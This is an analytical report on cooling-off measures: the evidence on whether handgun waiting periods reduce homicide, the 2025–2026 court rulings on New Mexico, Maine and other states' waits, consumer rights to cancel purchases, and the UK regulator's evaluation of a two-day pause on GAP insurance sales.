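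Homicides by other methods did not increase, which suggests that killers did not switch to knives. This is consistent with the cooling-off explanation. But these homicides fell by 7% in the Brady test, which raises a similar doubt, because a handgun wait has no obvious way to prevent stabbings. The fall could be due to chance. If instead some other influence lowered all homicides by 7%, the wait itself would account for a fall of only about 10% in gun homicides.

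The main test also uses the older two-way regression, which is least reliable when nearly every state has had the law at some point, as is the case here. The Brady test is less vulnerable to this problem because most of the waiting periods it studies began together in February 1994.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. A wait can directly prevent a killing only if the killer has just tried to buy a gun from a dealer. For a wait to cut gun homicides by 17% in this way, at least one in six would have to involve such a buyer, even if the wait stopped every one. A wait could prevent other killings only by reducing the number of guns sold, which would leave fewer for people to steal, resell or use in a later quarrel.

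### Why other studies found no effect

In an earlier evaluation of the Brady Act, published in 2000, Ludwig and Cook compared states subject to the Act with exempt states and found no significant difference in homicide. Luca and colleagues argue that this comparison put many states in the wrong group, and they code 16 states differently. Tennessee, for instance, already had a background check and a 15-day wait, so the Act changed little there. The federal wait began in February 1994, but instant checks replaced it in Idaho that June and in Georgia in January 1996.

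Errors like these tend to hide an effect. If a law cuts homicide by 10% in states where it is new, but half of the "treated" states already had the same rule, the average fall across the treated group will be closer to 5%. With the corrected coding, Luca and colleagues find a significant fall over the same years.

The coding also matters because researchers can separate the effects of the Brady Act's waits and its background checks only in states where one changed without the other. In Luca and colleagues' coding, eight states, including Pennsylvania, Ohio and South Carolina, gained a check but no new wait. Four others replaced the federal wait with an instant check before the federal rule ended.

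Without background checks in the Brady regression, waiting periods reduce gun homicides by an estimated 10% or so, which is not significant. Adding checks raises the estimate to about 17%, partly because checks themselves are then associated with a 12% rise in gun homicides. That rise is not significant either, and it is hard to see why checks would cause one. With the full set of controls, the apparent effect of checks shrinks to 3% while that of waiting periods stays at 17%. This makes the 17% estimate more credible, but it still depends on a small group of states to separate the effects of the two policies.

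Edwards and colleagues also found no effect on homicide. Their data begin in 1990, so they don't cover the changes in law of the 1970s and 1980s. That can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Luca and colleagues' Brady estimate comes entirely from the 1990s. Weighting may explain part of the difference. Luca and colleagues give populous states more weight, and their estimates shrink when every state counts equally. They also acknowledge that they cannot control for every factor that affects homicide differently across states, such as policing tactics, drug use and lead exposure.

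### The rush to buy guns after Sandy Hook

Koenig and Schindler studied a change in demand for guns rather than a change in the law. Gun sales surged across the United States after Barack Obama's re-election in November 2012 and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School a month later, partly because buyers expected stricter laws. Koenig and Schindler compared states that delayed handgun purchases with states that let buyers take a handgun home at once. During the surge, handgun sales rose less in the states with delays, and homicide rates there were a few per cent lower than expected from the comparison with the other states.

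This design avoids the question of why a state changed its law when it did. Its weakness is that states with delays differ from other states in politics and gun culture, so their residents might have reacted less to the same events even without the delays. The result is not directly comparable with the 17%, because it measures the effect of a delay during an unusual rush rather than in a normal year.

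A buyer who firmly wants a gun should still want it a few days later, so the smaller rise in sales must be due to people who wanted one only briefly or found the second trip too much trouble. Either way, fewer households end up with a gun, so a wait could prevent killings months later by people who were not angry when they went to the shop.

People can also buy guns early to avoid a new restriction. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Supreme Court largely upholds voter-approved 2022 gun law* (2026) reports that Oregon's gun sales rose in the months after voters approved a permit requirement. A legislature that announces a waiting period long before it takes effect may therefore increase the number of guns in homes in the meantime.

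Waiting periods probably prevent some gun homicides, since the Brady test and the 2012 surge both indicate a reduction despite having different weaknesses. The true reduction is likely to be well below 17%, and given the null results, it could be close to zero. Preventing suicide is a safer argument for waiting periods, with any reduction in homicide an uncertain additional benefit.

### How the courts divided

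Since 2022, American courts have judged gun laws in two steps, described in Colorado Politics' *Federal judge hears arguments about Colorado’s 3-day gun purchase waiting period*. The judge first asks whether the Second Amendment, which protects the right to "keep and bear arms", covers what the law restricts. If it does, the government must show that the law is consistent with historical gun regulations, especially those from around the time the amendment was adopted. Neither step depends on how many deaths the law prevents. In 2008 the Supreme Court said it was not casting doubt on laws that set "conditions and qualifications" on commercial gun sales, and much of the dispute is about whether a waiting period is such a condition.

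New Mexico's law took effect in May 2024 and made most buyers wait seven days. If the background check was unfinished by then, the wait continued for up to 20 days, whereas federal law allows a dealer to hand over the gun after three. The law therefore served both as a cooling-off period and as extra time for background checks. It exempted police officers, holders of concealed-carry permits and sales to close relatives, according to KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases*.

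New Mexico had 550 gun deaths in 2022, and more than half were suicides. A 5% cut in gun suicides would save about 15 lives a year there. If the estimated 17% cut in homicides also held, the waiting period could save up to 45 more. Most of the maximum benefit the state could claim therefore depends on the disputed homicide estimate.

Two residents, Samuel Ortega and Rebecca Scott, sued on the day the law took effect because they had to wait even though they had quickly passed their checks. In August 2025 a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeal court for New Mexico and several nearby states, ruled 2–1 that the law was probably unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that a right to keep guns must include a right to acquire them, just as a free press requires a right to acquire a printing press. They said the wait was neither a "condition", because a buyer can do nothing to satisfy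 it, nor a "qualification", because it applies to everyone.

The majority also rejected the state's historical comparisons. Old laws restricted people who were drunk or belonged to particular groups, and licensing rules and background checks try to identify people who should not have a gun. A waiting period does not distinguish between buyers, and the majority objected that it treats anyone who wants to buy a gun as irresponsible.

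Judge Scott Matheson dissented. In 2024 the same court had upheld a Colorado law that raised the minimum age for buying a gun from 18 to 21. That law makes an 18-year-old wait three years, with no way to shorten the wait either. In December 2025 the full Tenth Circuit voted ten to two against rehearing *Ortega v. Grisham* (2025). Judge Richard Federico, who had written the Colorado ruling, dissented from that order and argued that the two decisions conflict. He accepted that the waiting period's purpose might not settle whether it is constitutional, but thought that a measure with such serious consequences for public safety deserved a hearing before the whole court.

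The First Circuit, which covers Maine, reached the opposite result in *Beckwith v. Frey* in April 2026. Maine had introduced a 72-hour wait after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston in October 2023. The court read "keep and bear" as "have and carry", and concluded that rules about buying a gun fall outside the Second Amendment's text. The challengers then had to show that the state was using the rule abusively, and the court found that a short delay that denies nobody a gun did not meet that standard. The judges also treated the wait as a condition of sale, even though it does not test anything about the buyer.

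In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup*, the lawyer who argued the *Printz* case against the Brady Act compares the two rulings and strongly prefers the Tenth Circuit's. He objects that if the amendment doesn't cover buying, a state could ban all gun sales without infringing it. The *Ortega* majority had raised a similar worry about calling every restriction a condition of sale. Federico answered that courts can still strike down a rule that a state uses for abusive ends, and a total ban would presumably qualify. That answer addresses extreme cases but leaves unclear how long a waiting period can be.

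He also notes that the Lewiston gunman bought his weapon in July, more than three months before the attack, so a 72-hour wait would not have stopped him. This is a fair criticism of the law as a response to that shooting, but it has little bearing on suicides or domestic killings, where the time between purchase and use may be shorter.

The courts disagree partly about whether a state may delay many harmless buyers to stop a few dangerous ones. A cost-benefit analysis would justify this if the burden of the delay were small enough and the harm prevented were large enough. The Tenth Circuit objects that the law fails to distinguish between buyers, so under its reasoning, better evidence of lives saved would not make the law valid. The First Circuit leaves the trade-off to the legislature unless the burden becomes abusive.

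### Buyers who need protection at once

A person who has just received a death threat may want a gun the same day. In *Beckwith*, the First Circuit considered a statement from the Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence, which advised potential victims against getting a gun because an attacker was more likely to use it against them. The coalition also offered services to keep them safe during the 72-hour wait. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy replies that this would hardly reassure someone whose spouse is threatening to kill them.

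The coalition's advice may be right for most victims and wrong for some, and a uniform wait overrides the judgement of those who know their own danger best. However, it also delays an abuser who does not yet own a gun.

Homicide figures already include people who were killed because the wait left them unarmed, so Luca and colleagues' estimate of a 12% fall in homicides by all methods accounts for those deaths. If Edwards and colleagues are right that homicide does not change, the wait may cause about as many deaths in this way as it prevents, or both numbers may be very small. None of these estimates includes victims who survive an assault that they might have prevented with a gun.

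Legislators could reduce the problem with exemptions. New Mexico's exemption for permit holders helps people who planned ahead, but not someone who first felt threatened yesterday. An exemption for anyone with a court protection order would be better targeted, and worth having as long as few dangerous buyers could use it.

### Rulings and settlements in late 2026

On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the Maine case and gave no reasons (WGAN, *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period*, 2026). The refusal does not endorse the First Circuit's view. Maine's waiting period stays in force while the lawsuit continues in a lower court.

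In New Mexico, the dispute shifted from whether the waiting-period law was valid to whom the ruling protected. The Tenth Circuit left the district judge to decide how broad the injunction should be, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *Attorney General Guidance* (2026). The judge's February 2026 order protected only Ortega and Scott, as their lawyers acknowledged in Mountain States Legal Foundation's *Court Blocks New Mexico’s Gun Waiting Period Law* (2026).

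His final judgment on 27 August again ordered the state not to make those two people wait. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which had backed the suit, announced that the court had struck down the law, and The Shooting Wire's *New Mexico Waiting Period Law Struck Down in NRA Legal Challenge* (2026) says the same. The governor's office replied that the law still applied to everyone else. The order supports the governor's reading, although the Tenth Circuit's reasoning would apply equally to any buyer who had passed a background check.

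Gun-rights groups filed a second suit in October to extend the exemption to their members (Davis 2026, *AG Torrez sues Epstein associates, election watchers gain access for now*). In November the state agreed to an injunction against enforcing the wait, according to a statement by the Second Amendment Foundation, one of the plaintiffs, in JPFO's *New Mexico Agrees to Halt Enforcement of Firearms Purchase Waiting Period* (2026). Five days later, *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (Edwards 2026), a post on a gun-rights site, reported that a federal court had halted the wait. The state appears to have stopped enforcing the law more widely, after two and a half years in which enforcement depended mostly on how the litigation was going.

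The challenge to Colorado's three-day wait will test how broadly *Ortega* applies. At a hearing in August 2026, District Judge John Kane asked the parties how he should handle two conflicting Tenth Circuit precedents, and said he would rule in writing. The state argued that its wait matches the three days federal law allows for a background check, a period the *Ortega* majority treated more favourably than New Mexico's seven days.

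South Dakota had a two-day waiting period by 1935, according to Luca and colleagues, decades before the 1990s date that the challengers gave Kane for the first "cooling off"-style wait. The earlier date does little to help Colorado under the historical test, because a 1935 law is not evidence of what Americans accepted when they adopted the Second Amendment in 1791.

In Florida, the officials who enforce the state's three-day waiting period agreed with the challengers that it was unconstitutional. On 28 October Judge Steven Merryday refused to approve their settlement because nobody had argued that the wait was constitutional, and he invited the governor, the legislature and two gun-control groups to submit arguments. Townhall's *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment* (2026) reports that the wait remains in effect.

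The Oregon Supreme Court took a more permissive view on 3 December, upholding by six votes to one the state's permit requirement and its rule that a background check be completed before a sale, though it blocked a compulsory test of skill with a gun. The dissenter objected to restraining everyone in advance because some people are dangerous, and noted that the constitutionality of mandatory waits remains unsettled, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The permit rules will not take effect until 2028. They could delay first-time buyers much as a waiting period would, but officials use the time to check the applicant, so the rules are easier to defend against the Tenth Circuit's objection that a wait treats all buyers alike.

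## Rights to cancel a purchase after signing

Consumer law often gives buyers a withdrawal right instead of making them wait, although statutes often call it a "cooling-off period".

### The rules and the reasons for them

*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the American rules to a 1964 British law on hire purchase. Michigan passed its own version in 1965 and other states followed, mostly to protect people from door-to-door sellers. In 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, adopted a national rule that gives buyers three days to cancel most door-to-door sales. It took effect in 1974. State laws extend similar rights to many other purchases, including gym memberships, dance lessons and telephone sales.

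Other places allow more time. By 2014, EU law gave buyers 14 days to withdraw from doorstep sales and from distance sales, such as those made online or by phone. Australia allowed ten days for any unsolicited sale, according to Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, written shortly before a 2017 review of the law.

Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a study by an Australian state's consumer agency, shows how much cancellation rules can vary within one place. Victoria then gave buyers ten days to cancel a doorstep or telephone sale, but only three business days for a used car or a house bought outside an auction. If a doorstep seller failed to tell the buyer about the right to cancel, the buyer had six months instead of ten days. A buyer who cancelled the purchase of a used car could lose $100 or 1% of the price, whichever was greater.

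The early laws were mainly a response to the "hard sell". A householder cannot walk away from a seller in the living room as easily as from one in a shop, and may feel obliged to be polite to a guest. Before the internet, people at home also could not easily compare prices. In 1968 Maryland's attorney general gave the Senate one company's script for selling cameras. The seller first offered a "program" for $9.97 a year. Once the customer had agreed in principle, the seller asked whether they could pay $9.97 a month for 15 months instead, a total of about $150.

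Pressure from a seller should fade within hours of the seller leaving, but comparing prices or finding a defect takes longer. Legislators don't seem to have worked out how much time buyers would need. Sovern finds that they chose the three-day period more by "feel" than from evidence.

Americans have a separate right to cancel certain loans secured on their homes within three business days. This right began as a proposal for a waiting period. In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the loan was concluded. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with three days to cancel afterwards and gave no reason in their report. The change means that a borrower who has doubts during the three days has to send a notice of cancellation instead of simply not signing.

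### How many buyers cancel

In 2010 Sovern's assistants phoned 1,875 US businesses that they thought had to offer a withdrawal right. Only 200 (10.7%) agreed to answer questions, 175 of them home improvement contractors and 25 of them gyms. The 155 that said they gave buyers written notice of the right had given at least 162,546 notices in total. Of these businesses, 35% said that no buyer ever cancelled within three days, another 29% said that fewer than 1% did, and only 3% said that a tenth or more did.

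These are the sellers' own estimates, and businesses that respond to a survey may also treat their customers better than most. The survey includes no pure door-to-door sellers, because few remain. But two surveys that the FTC commissioned in 1981, when such sellers were common, had similar results. In one, none of the more than 1,400 consumers surveyed had used the FTC rule, though many had bought something at home or at work in the past year. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies reported that customers canceled an average of 0.3% of contracts within three days, though about a third of the executives didn't know or left cancellations to their distributors.

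The Victorian figures are much higher. Consumer Affairs Victoria commissioned a telephone survey of 1,500 people in mid-2008 and estimated that 8% of consumers had used a withdrawal right in the previous two years. About 40% had bought something that came with that right, so roughly one in five of those buyers had cancelled at least once.

Part of the gap comes from counting buyers rather than contracts. If each buyer signed five contracts in two years and one buyer in five cancelled one of them, sellers would see a cancellation rate of 4%. Victorians also had ten days, rather than three, to cancel many purchases. Gas and electricity contracts were by far their most common purchase with a withdrawal right, and these are probably easy to cancel because the customer still has electricity from the old supplier.

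The type of sale may matter even more. In Victoria, buyers rarely cancelled building or retirement village contracts, because those with doubts dropped out during the long negotiations before signing. Most of the businesses Sovern surveyed were home improvement contractors, whose sales are probably more like building contracts than quick doorstep sales. His survey is therefore good evidence that a withdrawal right adds little after a slow sale, but weaker evidence about fast ones.

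### Whether telling buyers aloud makes a difference

Sovern also asked whether sellers mentioned the right in conversation, in addition to printing it in the contract.

| Cancellations within three days | Sellers who told buyers (106) | Sellers who gave only written notice (51) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 53% |
| None, or under 1% of buyers | 57% | 80% |
| At least 1% of buyers | 43% | 20% |

The difference is statistically significant. Sovern recommends that any law that keeps the right to cancel require sellers to explain it aloud. This requirement could plausibly help, since many people sign contracts without reading them. One contractor told the interviewers that he avoided discussing the right because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

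However, the sellers chose whether to mention the right to cancel, and one said he brought it up when a customer was "hemming and hawing". If many sellers do this, the customers they tell were already more likely to cancel, and the table overstates the effect of telling them.

The bottom row of the table also depends on how Sovern coded vague answers. He put 11 sellers who gave answers like "very few" in the 1 to 5% cancellation range, and all 11 had told their buyers about the right. If they meant less than 1%, the 43% falls to about 33%, and on these rounded figures its difference from 20% is no longer significant at the 5% level. This coding doesn't affect the top row, so some difference remains. At least 16 states require oral notice for some sales. Comparing sellers there with sellers elsewhere would be a better test, because the law rather than the seller would determine which buyers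 are told about the right.

### Why most buyers keep the contract

Some buyers who don't cancel are happy with their purchase. In the 1981 consumer survey, 78% were "very satisfied" and only seven people were unhappy before the product arrived.

Other buyers become unhappy only after their right to cancel has expired. About 82% of the buyers in that survey received the product after the three days had passed, so they could not have discovered a defect in time. Sellers have a good reason to delay delivery until the buyer can no longer cancel. Starting the cancellation period at delivery solves this problem better than adding a few days, and British rules on distance sales once gave buyers seven working days from delivery. But even that is too short to find out whether exercise equipment works, and customers may not learn how good an insurance policy is until they make a claim.

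Many buyers don't know about the right to cancel or misunderstand it, but that doesn't fully explain why buyers don't use it. A third of buyers in Victoria didn't know about the right when they bought, and 57% of consumers wrongly thought it covered houses sold at auction. But in the 1981 survey, 80% of buyers said the seller had told them about the right before they agreed to buy, and none of them used it.

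Buyers who know they can cancel may still have become attached to what they agreed to buy. In an experiment that Sovern describes, researchers gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, and about nine in ten of each group refused to swap. This attachment can begin before delivery, since another study found that merely holding a coupon for a restaurant made people prefer that restaurant. People also avoid evidence that they chose badly, which fits Oechssler and colleagues' finding that few players reversed a decision when given the chance a day later.

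Cancelling can also be unpleasant. Among consumers in Victoria, 29% thought it too hard to cancel a contract even with a withdrawal right, and 25% felt uncomfortable about using one. When the 1981 survey asked dissatisfied buyers why they had done nothing, most said they weren't that dissatisfied, but 27% thought it would do no good and 27% didn't want to offend the salesperson. The 1981 percentages come from at most 28 people.

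Buyers in Victoria who cancelled often did so either just after signing or just before the deadline. The early cancellations are consistent with buyers cooling off, but many of the late ones are probably due to procrastination. If so, a longer period would mostly delay them.

The right to cancel could lead to more bad purchases if people sign expecting to cancel later and then don't get round to it. Introduction agents, who match clients with possible partners, told Consumer Affairs Victoria that clients were more willing to commit because they could reconsider. In Sovern's survey, 31% of sellers thought the right made people more willing to buy, while 58% did not.

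### Who has to act

If inertia keeps people in contracts, the law could instead make a contract lapse unless the buyer confirms it. Harrison and Josh Newton, both of Deakin University in Australia, tested both arrangements in an online survey of 759 people. People who had to act to leave kept what they had, even when they thought the alternative was better. Among those who had to opt in, around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked.

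Harrison therefore proposes that an unsolicited sale at home should take effect only if the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours after signing, and that the company should be barred from contacting the buyer in the meantime. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, drafted a similar model law, under which buyers would owe nothing on a sale made away from the seller's premises until they confirmed it in writing. Such a rule is in effect a waiting period, like those already required for some purchases.

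Harrison's short account gives little detail of the results, and choices in an online survey have no real consequences for the people making them. A ban on reminders would make the 30% miss a purchase they wanted if they had forgotten to reply, but it would protect them if they said yes because the seller asked. Harrison concludes that the ban would protect them, but the 30% figure alone cannot show whether that is right.

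Whether a withdrawal right or a confirmation rule works better depends on how many buyers regret the purchase and how many act to cancel or confirm it. Suppose 100 people sign and 20 soon regret it. If half of those 20 cancel, a withdrawal right leaves 10 people with a contract they don't want. Under a confirmation rule, where the sale lapses unless the buyer confirms it, those 10 are released. But if only half of the 80 satisfied buyers confirm, 40 lose a purchase they wanted. If 95% of them confirm, only 4 lose it.

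Forgetting to confirm a purchase is also less serious than failing to cancel one, because the buyer can usually buy the product again, while someone who fails to cancel may owe thousands of dollars. A confirmation rule therefore suits large sales that sellers often push on reluctant people, but would be a nuisance for ordinary shopping. Even for large purchases, a compulsory wait can infuriate people who have made up their minds. A 1974 US law once made home buyers wait at least 12 days between receiving disclosures and completing the purchase. At a football game, a crowd of consumers surrounded one of the senators involved and chanted "down with RESPA", the law's acronym.

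### Whether sellers behave better because buyers can cancel

A withdrawal right may work even if few customers use it. Sellers who expect pressured customers to cancel may stop pressuring them, and then few customers will have a reason to cancel. Sovern considers this implausible because rare cancellations are unlikely to deter an unscrupulous seller. His objection is weaker than it looks, since sellers who have stopped using pressure could face more cancellations if they resumed.

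Still, the right to cancel deters pushy selling only if many buyers use it. Suppose a polite seller makes 10 sales per 100 visits and a pushy one makes 15. Leaving aside the cost of handling cancellations, the pushy seller stays ahead unless buyers cancel at least a third of those 15 sales. A rate that high seems unlikely, because many dissatisfied buyers do nothing. Dishonest traders can also ignore the right, mislead buyers about it, or take the money and disappear, according to Consumer Affairs Victoria.

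Early reports on the effects of these laws are contradictory. Officials and consumer groups in several states told the FTC that complaints had dropped sharply after their states introduced a right to cancel. But of 68 people who complained to Michigan's consumer council about door-to-door sales in one year, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within three business days, although the state's law was already in force. The number of complaints also depends on publicity and on how easy it is to complain.

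A third possibility, besides deterrence and failure, is that the FTC rule changed little for many companies because they already offered what it required. Of the executives in the 1981 survey who knew their company's practices before the rule, 81% said the company had let customers cancel, and most of those companies had allowed more than three days. The rule's value then depends on its effect on the minority of companies that had refused cancellations.

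To separate these explanations, researchers need to measure regret among buyers who did not cancel. If the right makes sellers behave better, fewer people should regret their purchases where it applies, even if nobody uses it. If buyers' inertia has made the right useless, regret should be about the same with or without it. Sovern suggests surveying people who bought by phone in states with and without a right to cancel telephone sales. Surveying buyers before and after a state changes its law would be better still, because it would allow a difference-in-differences comparison. Researchers would also have to check whether sellers had moved to sales that the law didn't cover. The British timeshare industry, for instance, claimed that withdrawal rights had destroyed it and led to the rise of holiday clubs.

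In the 1981 consumer survey, 76.6% of buyers in states with a right to cancel telephone sales were very satisfied, compared with 69.6% elsewhere. Deterrence would produce such a difference, but the samples were small and the states may have differed in other ways. People in states without the right were slightly more likely to believe they had it than people in states with it.

The right costs sellers little, although a lawyer for Amway, a direct-selling company, warned in 1968 that a proposed federal law would bring "a total destruction of our industry". About half of the executives in the 1981 survey reported some costs, such as printing, extra staff and lost commissions. By 2010, 83% of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about costs said that the right had cost them nothing or very little. When the FTC invited comments on its rule in 2009, the only merchant to object sold fresh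 fish, which is hard to resell after a cancellation.

Withdrawal rights cost so little that even a small benefit can justify them. The greater danger is that legislators will adopt them instead of a measure that would work better. Sovern calls the protection "illusory" for this reason, and notes that First Alliance, a predatory lender, defended itself in the press by pointing out that its borrower had two chances to cancel.

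### Longer periods and fuller refunds

Many shops accept returns even when no law requires it, so it is not obvious why governments need to set the terms. *Regulating Cancellation Rights with Consumer Experimentation* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Turlo, 2019) offers an explanation, using a mathematical model in which buyers are perfectly rational and nobody pressures them. Buyers learn how much they value a product only by trying it. The contract sets a price, a refund and a time limit for returns, and a buyer who returns the product can try another seller's product.

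A buyer in this model returns the product if its expected value to them is less than q + V. Here q is the refund and V is what the buyer expects to gain from going back to the market. Left alone, sellers set q equal to the amount they can recover from a returned item. This is best for the buyer and seller together, since the price can divide the gains between them. But neither of them takes into account that a returning buyer brings profit to another seller. The total gain from each buyer is

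Ω = ω + π·β/(1 − β)

where ω is the gain shared by one buyer and one seller, β is the probability of a return, and π is a seller's profit per customer. If π is $30 and a fifth of buyers return the product, the last term is worth $7.50 per buyer. Whenever π is above zero, buyers return too few products from the point of view of the whole market.

More returns would therefore help, but a longer period does not always produce them. In an invented example, half of all buyers value a product at $60 and half at $140, so buyers who don't yet know their own value expect it to be $100 on average. The refund is $40, and half of the buyers learn their value before the period ends. A longer period would raise that share to three quarters.

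| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going back to the market (V) | $30 | $80 |
| Value of returning the product (q + V) | $70 | $120 |
| Buyers who have learned nothing | keep it | return it |
| Share returned, original period | 25% | 75% |
| Share returned, longer period | 37.5% | 62.5% |

When competition is weak, buyers keep a product unless they learn that they dislike it, so a longer cancellation period leads to more returns. When competition is strong, buyers have such a good alternative that they return the product unless they learn that they like it. A longer period then leads to fewer returns and also costs sellers more, so a law requiring one makes the market as a whole worse off.

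Raising the refund slightly, by contrast, always increases returns. Suppose the refund in the weakly competitive market rises from $40 to $41. A buyer who values the product at $70.50 now returns it. The buyer and seller together lose 50 cents, because the return is worth only $70 to them, but another seller gains the profit from a new customer. As the refund rises further, the loss on each extra return grows, so an excessive refund does more harm than good.

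The warning about longer cancellation periods probably matters little for the sales in this section. It applies only where buyers who have learned nothing new return the product, and the surveys suggest that such buyers usually keep it. A more practical objection is that sellers would wait longer to deliver. The model also leaves out forgetfulness and sales pressure, which are the main reasons for these laws.

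Its result on refunds is more useful, because it suggests limiting the fees sellers can deduct when a buyer cancels. Consumer Affairs Victoria favours a low fee, enough to discourage people from ordering goods just to use them for a few days. It also found that Victorian traders often didn't collect the fees they were entitled to, because doing so could cost more than the fee.

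## Compulsory pauses before a purchase or payment goes through

Some regulators bar sellers from completing a sale until a fixed time has passed. A withdrawal right, by contrast, lets the sale go through and relies on the buyer to undo it, which few buyers do. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), introduced a compulsory pause for car dealers in 2015 and later measured its effect.

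### The rule for GAP insurance

Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance covers a loss that ordinary motor insurance does not. If thieves take a car that cost £20,000 and is now worth £14,000, the motor insurer pays £14,000 and a GAP policy can pay the other £6,000. Some policies instead pay off what the owner still owes on the car loan.

Most people who buy GAP insurance get it from the dealer along with the car. *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier FCA study, which found that 59% of people who bought from a dealer had not thought about GAP insurance before the day they bought it. The earlier study also found that insurers paid out £10 in claims for every £100 of GAP premiums, compared with £64 for general insurance overall.

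Since September 2015, dealers have had to give customers written information about the policy, including that other sellers offer it, and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. A dealer who introduces the policy on Monday can't complete the sale until Thursday, although a customer who contacts the dealer first can complete it on Tuesday. The FCA hoped that some people would decide they didn't need the policy and that others would find a cheaper one.

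### How far sales fell

Brauner and colleagues at the FCA collected records of 4.3 million GAP policies from 41 firms, covering the two years before the rule and the two years after it.

| | Year before the rule | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies sold by dealers | 1,012,000 | 946,000 | 996,000 |
| Dealers' policies per 100 new vehicles registered | 36 | 32 | 34 |
| Policies sold separately | 61,000 | 85,000 | 96,000 |
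| Average price from dealers (2018 pounds) | £375 | £379 | £387 |
| Average price elsewhere (2018 pounds) | £186 | £176 | £162 |

Dealers' GAP sales fell by only 6% in the first year and had nearly recovered by the second. But more people were buying cars with loans, so sales would probably have grown without the rule. To account for this, the team used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in GAP sales with the change in sales of complete wheel protection, which covers damage to tyres and alloy wheels. Dealers sell this insurance in much the same way, the rule didn't apply to it, and its sales had followed a similar trend to GAP sales before September 2015.

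The team estimates that the rule cut dealers' GAP sales by 19% (95% confidence interval 16 to 23%), or about 230,000 policies in the first year. Nearly all of this comes from growth in the comparison product. In the simplest regression in the FCA's *Technical Annex to Evaluation Paper 18/1* (2018), GAP sales at a typical dealer rose by about 1% after the rule, while sales of wheel protection rose by 26%:

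1.01 / 1.26 ≈ 0.80

GAP sales fell by 20% relative to wheel protection, but this estimate depends on the assumption that they would otherwise have grown by about a quarter too. Assuming instead that dealers would have kept selling 36 policies per 100 new vehicles, the fall was 11% in the first year and 6% in the second. These estimates are probably too low, since loans make GAP insurance more useful. Among dealers with sales in every month of the four years, the estimate is 14 to 15%.

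Dealers might have responded to the rule by pushing wheel protection harder, which would make the estimate too large. To check this, the FCA looked separately at dealers who sold only one of the two products and so could not switch between them. The estimated fall was 23% among these dealers and 18% among those who sold both, whereas switching would have made the fall larger among dealers who sold both. Dealers could also have pushed other extras, such as warranties. The FCA had no sales records for those and relied on firms, which reported no such shift.

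### Prices and shopping around

The pause did much less to send customers to other sellers. The FCA had expected these sellers to gain at least a third of the market, but their share rose only from 6% to 8% in the first year. Even if all their extra policies went to people who would otherwise have bought from a dealer, they would account for only 8 to 13% of the dealers' lost sales, compared with the roughly 70% the FCA had expected. The car dealers' trade body, the NFDA, also concluded that the wait had led people not to buy rather than to shop around (*FCA publishes evaluation paper on GAP*, 2018).

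There is no good evidence that the rule lowered dealers' prices. In the main regression, prices were an estimated 2.7% lower than they would have been without the rule. But the FCA found a fall of about the same size when it repeated the analysis with a false start date one year earlier. When it compared only the year before the rule with the year after, the effect disappeared. Customers who come back after two days may be the ones most willing to pay, which would give dealers little reason to cut prices. Dealers kept 58% of the price before the rule and 56% afterwards.

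Surveys suggest a larger change in behaviour. The share of dealers' GAP customers who said they had shopped around rose from 17% in 2014 to 45% in 2018. However, the 2014 survey recruited people from sellers' customer lists, while the 2018 survey recruited people who said they had bought a car and, in some cases, the insurance.

The pause also probably caused little of the shopping around. In 2018, 75% of customers who had decided to buy GAP insurance before they bought the car shopped around, compared with 32% of those who decided later. The pause starts only when the dealer introduces the policy, so it should matter most to the second group. Of the customers who bought GAP insurance from dealers, 63% believed they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned the insurance. Some dealers may have broken the rule, or customers may have remembered the day they made up their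 minds rather than the day they signed. The FCA found no sign of widespread non-compliance in sales records.

### Why a second yes reduces sales

The FCA's pause, like the confirmation rule Harrison proposes, requires the customer to say yes a second time, so the purchase doesn't go through if the customer does nothing.

A fall in sales alone does not show that anyone made a better decision. If 100 customers agree to buy and only 80 confirm, the other 20 may have decided against the policy, or they may still have wanted it and forgotten to reply. Forgetting is plausible, because many people in the Deakin experiments opted in only when the seller contacted them. British dealers may contact customers once the two days are over, which makes forgetting less likely but gives the salesperson another chance to persuade them.

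A trial could separate the two explanations by also testing a pause after which the sale goes through unless the customer refuses. If 5 in 100 customers refuse under that rule and 20 in 100 fail to confirm when confirmation is required, then for 15 in 100 the outcome depends on which choice takes no effort. The trial would still have to ask those 15 later whether they were glad or sorry to be without the policy.

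### Whether people wanted the policies they didn't buy

Brauner and colleagues say they don't know how the lost sales divide between people who didn't need GAP insurance and people who did. They believe most were unwanted, mainly because of what the FCA had found before the rule. In the 2018 survey, a small group of people had meant to buy, remembered a delay and didn't buy. About 40% of them reported changing their minds during the process. The rest presumably dropped out for other reasons, possibly including forgetting.

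The rise in claims after the rule is only weak evidence that the people who dropped out had little need for cover. If they had little need, those who still bought it should claim more often. The share of dealers' policies that led to a paid claim within a year did rise, from 0.7% to 0.9%, roughly what one would expect if none of the lost customers would have claimed. But claims as a share of premiums rose by about a quarter both for dealers' policies and for those sold separately, which the rule didn't apply to. For dealers' policies, that share had already more than doubled in the two years before the rule.

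The team's estimate that consumers gained £26 to £28 million a year doesn't show whether the lost sales were unwanted either, because the team assumed they were. It assumed that 20% of dealers' earlier sales went to people who didn't need the policy, then treated the whole 19% fall in sales as removing those purchases.

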